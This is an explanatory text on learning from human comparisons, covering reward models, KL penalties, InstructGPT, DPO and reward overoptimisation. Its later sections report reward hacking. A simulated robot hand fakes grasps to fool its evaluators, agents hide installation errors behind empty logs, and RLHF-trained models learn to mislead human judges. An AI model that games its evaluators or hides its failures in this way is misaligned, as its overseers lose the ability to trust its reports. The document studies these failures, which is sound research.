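With pretraining, a reward model has less to learn from the comparisons. The Atari reward model had to learn both how to interpret images and what people liked in them from a few thousand answers. A pretrained language model can already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text. The reward model for text is a copy of that model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so training on comparisons mainly has to fit that layer and adjust the rest. Pretraining also makes the first replies readable, so people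 can judge them from the start.

### Choosing the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). Labellers read a prompt and picked the best of four replies. Reading the prompt takes time, and choosing among four replies gives more information per reading than choosing between two.

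If $r(x, y)$ is the predicted reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and the labeller picks reply $y_b$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}.$$

The published formula for this loss lacks the minus sign. With two replies, the loss is the same as the 2017 loss. If the chosen reply has a score of 1 and the other three have 0, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.475 and the loss is 0.74. A model that gives all four the same score has a loss of 1.39.

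In an earlier version, labellers rated each reply from 1 to 10. Their scores drifted during training as they adjusted to the changing policy's replies. Knox and Stone had suspected a similar drift in their trainers in 2009. Good labellers also often used the scale differently from one another. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

### The KL penalty

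A policy trained only on the reward model's score can learn to write text that no person would accept. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a simulated reward, a classifier that estimates how likely a product review is to be positive. With no other constraint, the policy continued stories with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

They therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

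$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the language model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the original to write a reply, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the deduction is $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which TRPO also uses to limit each update. TRPO compares the policy with its previous version, so small updates can still add up to a large change, whereas the KL penalty always compares it with the original model.

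Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty:

- It works like an entropy bonus and keeps the policy's replies varied.
- It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.
- It is part of the task. Labellers in the style experiments judged only style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare, so for the style tasks the team set a target distance and let the program adjust $\beta$ by up to 2 percent at a time. The target for cheerful text was 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Over a 24-token continuation, the policy therefore gave each token it wrote, on average, about 1.5 times the probability that the original did, and these small changes add up to a very different passage.

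### Five thousand choices for style

In the style experiments, the model continued excerpts from books, and labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most "vividly descriptive" one. With 5,000 choices per task, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Using four times as many choices made no clear difference, and collecting choices during training gave the same results as collecting them beforehand on the original model's text.

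People also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the review classifier, in 77 percent of cases. A happy turn in a story evidently differs from a favourable product review, so this result is a good argument for asking people even when a classifier is available and seems to measure the right thing.

In one run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever labellers liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota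 assembly line can pull. The accident also shows that the KL penalty alone can keep text fluent but can't prevent offensive content when the reward favours it.

### Summaries that copied the original

Summarising was much harder. The same team collected 60,000 choices for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. This time labellers kept judging the current policy's summaries during training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times.

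The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. These made up 71 percent of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98 percent in their summaries of news articles. The models had some skill in choosing what to copy. For example, they often copied the first words of a post, but rarely when it started with "hi" or "okay". However, the untrained model also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have learned little beyond a preference for copying.

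Labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent of the time for news articles. They also slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found that 26 and 29 of the trained model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that imitated human-written summaries. The first explanation doesn't account for why labellers also ranked the copies above human summaries. The second is that some labellers checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences, which is much faster than checking a paraphrase against the article.

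The agreement figures support the second explanation. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61 percent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. (The main text gives different figures for agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix lists those figures as agreement among labellers.) The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

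Because feedback was continuous, the reward model might already have trained on a careless worker's answers by the time the labelling company identified that person. Online feedback did help the summaries, which people preferred to an offline model's in about 65 percent of cases on both sets of texts (the introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit). The team still concluded that it would be better to collect a large batch, train on it, and then collect another.

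### Larger batches and better-trained labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did that in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They also put far more work into training and selecting labellers. New labellers went through paid training in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some discussed their disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team dismissed those who did worst. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

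Labellers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because they come from choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50 percent. A fairer measure is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. By that measure, agreement between labellers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 17 to 54 percent. Agreement among researchers hardly moved, from 48 to 46 percent, so the task itself hadn't become easier. The 77 percent comes from one subset of the comparisons. The estimate for the whole training set is 73 percent, which is still a large improvement.

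Comparing text took people much longer than comparing clips. The training set of 64,832 text comparisons took thousands of hours, so each one must have taken around two minutes or more. In 2017, comparing two clips took three to five seconds.

The team first trained a language model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained the reward model on the comparisons, and finally trained the policy against it using PPO with a KL penalty. The penalty no longer served its third purpose, because labellers now judged the whole summary and not just its style. The team also gave PPO's critic its own network, because sharing one with the policy gave worse results. Ibarz and colleagues had run into similar trouble on Atari when they shared weights between the policy and the reward model.

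Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, and this time the model wasn't simply copying. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation reached 43 percent. The policy also did well on news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

It was writing longer summaries, though, and a longer summary can cover more of a post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the labellers' choices that included length. In symbols, the probability of preferring a summary by policy A to one by policy B is

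$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = q_A - q_B + c \ln\frac{L_A}{L_B},$$

where $q$ is the quality of each policy, $L$ is the length of its summary and $c$ measures how much length matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term. Setting the two lengths equal removes that term and leaves the difference in quality. The correction lowered the preference for the trained policies by about five percentage points. Labellers would still have preferred the larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written summaries about 65 percent of the time. For models of that size, length explained about a third of the advantage over imitation.

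The reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than the labellers did. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63 percent of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76 percent of the time.

The experiment showed that learning from comparisons beat imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but it left open whether comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The labellers could have spent those thousands of hours writing a large set of excellent summaries for the model to imitate, but the team couldn't afford to test that alternative.

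Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8.

### From summaries to instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same three stages to almost anything a customer might ask for. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first stage and ranked replies for the second. The prompts came mostly from people using earlier versions of the models.

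A labeller ranked between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and each reply appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they trained on all the comparisons from each prompt together. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger ones was sometimes unstable.

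Labellers preferred replies from the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to replies from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Training also made the models worse on some standard language tests, but the team greatly reduced this decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

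The comparison with GPT-3 is a little unfair, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A more relevant finding is that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The reward models also predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data nearly as well as the choices of those in it, with 69.6 percent accuracy compared with 72.4 percent.

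It is less clear whose preferences these were. The labellers had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. They put helpfulness first during training, but Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team said the procedure aligned the models with the stated preferences of its labellers and researchers, not with human values in general.

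### Training the policy without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is the most cumbersome part of the procedure. The policy has to generate new replies throughout training, the reward model has to score them, and both networks have to stay in memory along with the reference model and usually a critic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train without reinforcement learning. The method resembles Contrastive Preference Learning but starts from the KL penalty.

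For a given prompt $x$, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Consider the policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

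$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula in 2019 to estimate how close their policies came to the optimum.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factors are $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the best policy gives the first reply a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12.

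One can also run the calculation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The best policy therefore determines the reward it is best for, apart from the term $\beta \ln Z(x)$. Nobody can compute that term, because it involves every reply the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so the term cancels. In the example, $0.5 \ln(0.88/0.5) - 0.5 \ln(0.12/0.5)$ gives back the reward difference of 1.

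Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the usual loss. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The policy is the only network that changes. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Without that weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

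In theory, expressing rewards through a policy in this way loses nothing. Two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of such rewards includes one that a policy can express.

The researchers tested the method, DPO for short, on the Reddit comparisons from 2020. With GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. For conversation, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untrained one, so they used a stand-in that generated 128 replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well. These results show that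 DPO can match a reasonable PPO system on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence of how DPO compares with a PPO system that a large laboratory has tuned for months.

DPO is more practical because it needs fewer networks, generates no new replies during training and has fewer settings to adjust. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simplicity and stability as DPO's main benefits.

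A separate reward model can still do several things that DPO can't. It can score replies to unlabelled prompts, which PPO used in the Reddit experiment. It can score the current policy's replies, whereas basic DPO learns only from recorded pairs, often written by an older or different model. Ziegler and colleagues had found that fresh feedback mattered for summaries. A reward model can also be reused to train any number of later policies.

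With DPO, as with Contrastive Preference Learning, a policy can reach a low loss and still favour replies that appear in none of the comparisons. Even the preferred reply can become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls proportionally more. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO handles unfamiliar prompts and whether too much optimisation makes its results worse, as it does with a learned reward.

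### Human comparisons in 2026

By 2026, people's comparisons were only one of several sources of reward. When a program can check the answer to a task, such as a mathematics problem or code with tests, laboratories can train on the result without a model of human preferences. *What Broke & Why* places preference training before training on checked answers, and notes that the judge in preference training is now more often a small network trained to predict people's taste than a person.

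The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has gone further with a family of models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. According to its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases supply the reward wherever an answer is easy to check. For everything else, DeepSeek has dropped the reward model that learns from human comparisons to score replies with a single number. Instead, the policy itself evaluates replies using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations", which could mean comparisons, scores or something else.

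Anthropic still pays crowd workers for comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among their tasks, along with safety evaluation and attempts to make the models misbehave. The card describes the aim of the later training as behaviour that fits a constitution, a document setting out the values the model should have. Its account of training gives no amounts, so it is unclear how large a part comparisons play.

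OpenAI, where most of this work began, attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to many improvements, from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning, so human comparisons can be at most one of the causes.

Smaller projects can now use the method without collecting human judgements themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which an existing open reward model supplies every score. The prompts come from a public collection of human comparisons, but the training doesn't use the human labels. The recipe also deducts points from overlong replies that would otherwise have a positive score.

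This makes it hard to say how much laboratories still rely on people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. Heavy use of RLHF may not mean heavy reliance on people if the term now includes systems like the one in *Rufus-Air*, where any human judgements went into the reward model long before. DeepSeek's account, the most specific of these, suggests a much smaller role for human labels, though Anthropic's shows that they are still used.

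The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained on AI feedback may inherit the judge's biases. DeepSeek's design makes such biases harder to notice, because the same network writes the replies and grades them. If it wrongly classifies an argument as sound, it may both write that argument and give it full marks.

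## How agents exploit a learned reward

An agent trained on a learned reward searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward is wrong. The reward can be wrong because the reward model has no labels for the behaviour and overestimates its value, or because the labeller misjudged what the clip showed. New comparisons usually correct an overestimate, but a labeller who can't see the problem will repeat the misjudgement.

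### Endless volleys in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the agent gets all its comparisons at the start of training. A simulated labeller gave 5,500 answers per Atari game. On Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Errors in the reward model caused this behaviour, since the labeller never made a mistake.

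An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few wins. Suppose the reward model learned to give −1 for losing a point but about 0 for winning one. An agent that keeps the ball in play forever then gets 0, and nothing scores higher. Leike and colleagues explained that when feedback stops early, the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations it wasn't trained on. If it gives even 0.01 for each hit in a long rally, the agent gains more by prolonging the rally than by winning the point.

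Underrating a behaviour does less damage than overrating it, because the agent avoids behaviours with low predicted rewards. The agent can therefore be misled even when the reward model is right on average. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours are equally good, and the errors in their predicted rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent learns the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which will be overrated by about 3.2 on average.

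### Freezing a finished reward model

A reward model that has already trained a good agent may not be safe to reuse. In their 2018 Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run with 6,800 comparisons, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward from the first step, it didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning.

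The second agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the learned reward. The labels covered what the first agent tried, but the second agent learned differently and probably reached situations that no labeller had judged. All three games are hard to explore, so the labels may also have covered less of what an agent can do in them.

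### How new comparisons close a loophole

With online feedback, the agent's own enthusiasm for a loophole exposes it. In the Pong example, the repair would go like this:

1. The agent discovers long volleys, which the reward model overrates.
2. The learning algorithm makes volleys more common.
3. Volleys fill more of the agent's recent play, and so more of the clips that the labeller sees.
4. The labeller prefers clips in which the agent wins a point.
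5. The reward model trains on these answers and lowers the reward for volleys relative to winning.
6. The policy trains on the new rewards and starts playing to win.

The labeller doesn't have to search for the loophole, but is likely to see it only if the agent uses it fairly often. The 2018 schedule averaged about 13 pairs, or 25 clips, for every 100,000 steps. If a loophole takes up 1 percent of play, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least one of 25 random clips shows it. At 10 percent of play, the chance is 93 percent.

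Correcting loopholes with new labels works well when labels arrive quickly and mistakes are harmless. Even then, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Their contractors labelled clips about a twelfth as often as the simulated labeller, so an agent could exploit a loophole for much longer. Both the 2017 and 2018 schedules also reduced the rate of comparisons as training went on, leaving fewer labels to correct loopholes discovered late.

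Collecting labels in large batches also delays repairs to the reward model. Stiennon's team at OpenAI collected labels on summaries this way to help improve their quality, and between batches each policy trained against a fixed reward model. This is close to the Atari test with a frozen reward model, except that a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. A physical robot may break something before anyone sees a clip of it exploiting the loophole.

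### The hand in front of the camera

In another experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight instead, where an empty hand looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI reported this in 2017 as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

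If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on video, labellers will prefer each about half the time, and the reward model will correctly learn to reward them equally. Faking is easier, so the agent is likely to learn it first. More comparisons of the same video would not have helped, because they would only have made the reward model more certain that the two are equally good. An ensemble of reward models would not have revealed the problem either, since their predictions would all agree.

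Online feedback can't fix this kind of loophole, because it only corrects behaviour that the labeller rejects. The white lines worked because they changed what people could see. But someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't touching the object, and the labellers' comparisons would not have revealed that.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what the usual method learns from such labellers. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in a run and $O(\tau)$ the part that the labeller sees. The labeller considers which runs $\tau'$ could have looked like this, gives each a probability $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$, and judges by the average of their true total rewards $G(\tau')$:

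$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Lang and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, if the same run always looks the same to the human evaluator. The best policy under this reward is the one whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator.

In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and the labeller reads only a log. The agent can install it openly, skip the installation, or install it with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not errors are hidden. If the installation fails with errors hidden, the log is empty, just as it would be if the agent had skipped the installation.

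Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, an openly reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and doing nothing 0. When the log is empty, the labeller thinks there is a probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure, and so values the empty log at $-6p$.

| Agent's choice | True average reward | How it looks if $p = 0.1$ | How it looks if $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
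| Install openly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

An agent learns to hide errors if the labeller is trusting, and to install software openly if the labeller is suspicious. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which the agent's policy looks better than the best policy because the labeller overrates it more.

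A labeller's suspicion can also do harm, as a second example shows. The agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and the normal log shows no output when the installation succeeds. If the labeller assumes that no output means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up some true reward so that the labeller underrates it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. They proved that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

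Giving the learning algorithm information about what the labeller can see and believes can help, but even perfect information isn't enough in general. In four small tests on the two installation tasks, the standard method never found the best policy. A version given the labeller's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the comparisons can't show whether those two cases deserve different rewards, and a reward that strongly favours hiding errors can fit all the labeller's answers.

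These problems are tiny and use a simulated labeller, and nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about a complicated log. But the theory assumes that labellers reason consistently about what they see, so its conclusions don't depend on careless labellers and are, if anything, too optimistic.

People can also miss errors that are in front of them because they lack time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. Training with RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the questions and 18.3 percent for the programs, although the researchers had not set out to train the models to mislead. This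 is stronger evidence than the robot hand, because the researchers checked people's judgements against known correct answers. Giving people more time might reduce the effect, but each comparison would cost more.

### Optimising a summary too far

To find out how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, by a growing margin, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that labellers liked less.

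The researchers published summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from the original model was 250. They describe the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still giving the rough gist of the post. Their final policies had divergences of 14 and 18.

When the team optimised ROUGE, a fixed formula commonly used to measure word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised the learned reward.

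### Two formulas for the peak

Plotting such a curve precisely takes a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

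They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ replies and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. Its gold score followed

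$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ measures how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Their values differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Setting the slope of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, that is $e^2$, or about 7.4:

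| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

By the last row, all the gains from training are gone, even though the smaller reward model's score has typically kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, which is $d = 3$ when $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Reaching it takes about 22,000 replies per prompt.

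Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size, so even a small drop in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't.

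Gao and colleagues think the predicted reward contains two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, then under simple assumptions only half of any gain in predicted reward is real. This noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it. The second kind, which probably causes the reversal, comes from patterns that hold in the training data but fail outside it. For example, if longer answers are always better among the labelled replies, the reward model will also favour answers far longer than anyone wants.

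In these experiments, the KL penalty gave no more protection than stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original, whatever the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty helps only when somebody knows roughly where the gold score peaks, and finding that peak requires new human judgements.

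The study counts whatever the gold model scores highly as good, so it can't measure the effect of fooled labellers. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example. The true peak could come earlier than in their curves.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that too much optimisation harms Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a question the original DPO paper had left open. They used DPO and two related methods to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the original model, their win rates rose and then fell. When the limits on that movement were loose, the policies performed best after only a quarter of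 the training data.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning and a simple quadratic in $d$ both fitted the win rates well, so these results don't single out either one. The smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem.

These methods have no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two replies have equal probability relative to the original model. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving both almost none and putting nearly all of it on the third. In a small simulated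 test, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in no comparison.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, derived one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they proved that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

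$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible replies, and $p$ is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The proof treats training as picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above average, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

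The logarithm makes extra comparisons much less valuable. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 percent.

To test this, the researchers had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label the pairs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers used best-of-$n$ and reweighted recorded replies, but did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning usually needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, so a limit on $K$ from this formula may be too strict for it.

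### Does a person in the loop prevent it?

Christiano and colleagues stated that online feedback "prevents" the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the learned reward was no longer updated with new feedback, and they concluded more cautiously that keeping a human in the loop is effective against it "in Atari games".

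The evidence is good for errors that come from missing data. Online feedback did better than frozen feedback in the same games, and fresh labels also worked for Cabi's robot team. Gao's formula also suggests a large benefit. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final score rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k.$$

In the earlier example, four rounds would add about 2.0 to a peak score of 1.48. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Aouad's formula doesn't cover online feedback, because it assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to choose later comparisons.

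In most of the Atari runs, the labeller was a program with access to the game's score. When people did the labelling, agents hacked the reward even though the feedback continued throughout training. They got stuck in "reward pits" and learned to drop the ball in Pong.

A person in the loop therefore protects against behaviour that the person would reject on sight. To catch other bad behaviour, somebody has to look at more than the labeller does. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements of partial evidence with a few that take more effort and are based on everything that happened. They also suggest letting people question the model about what it did, but that helps only if the answers are true, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.
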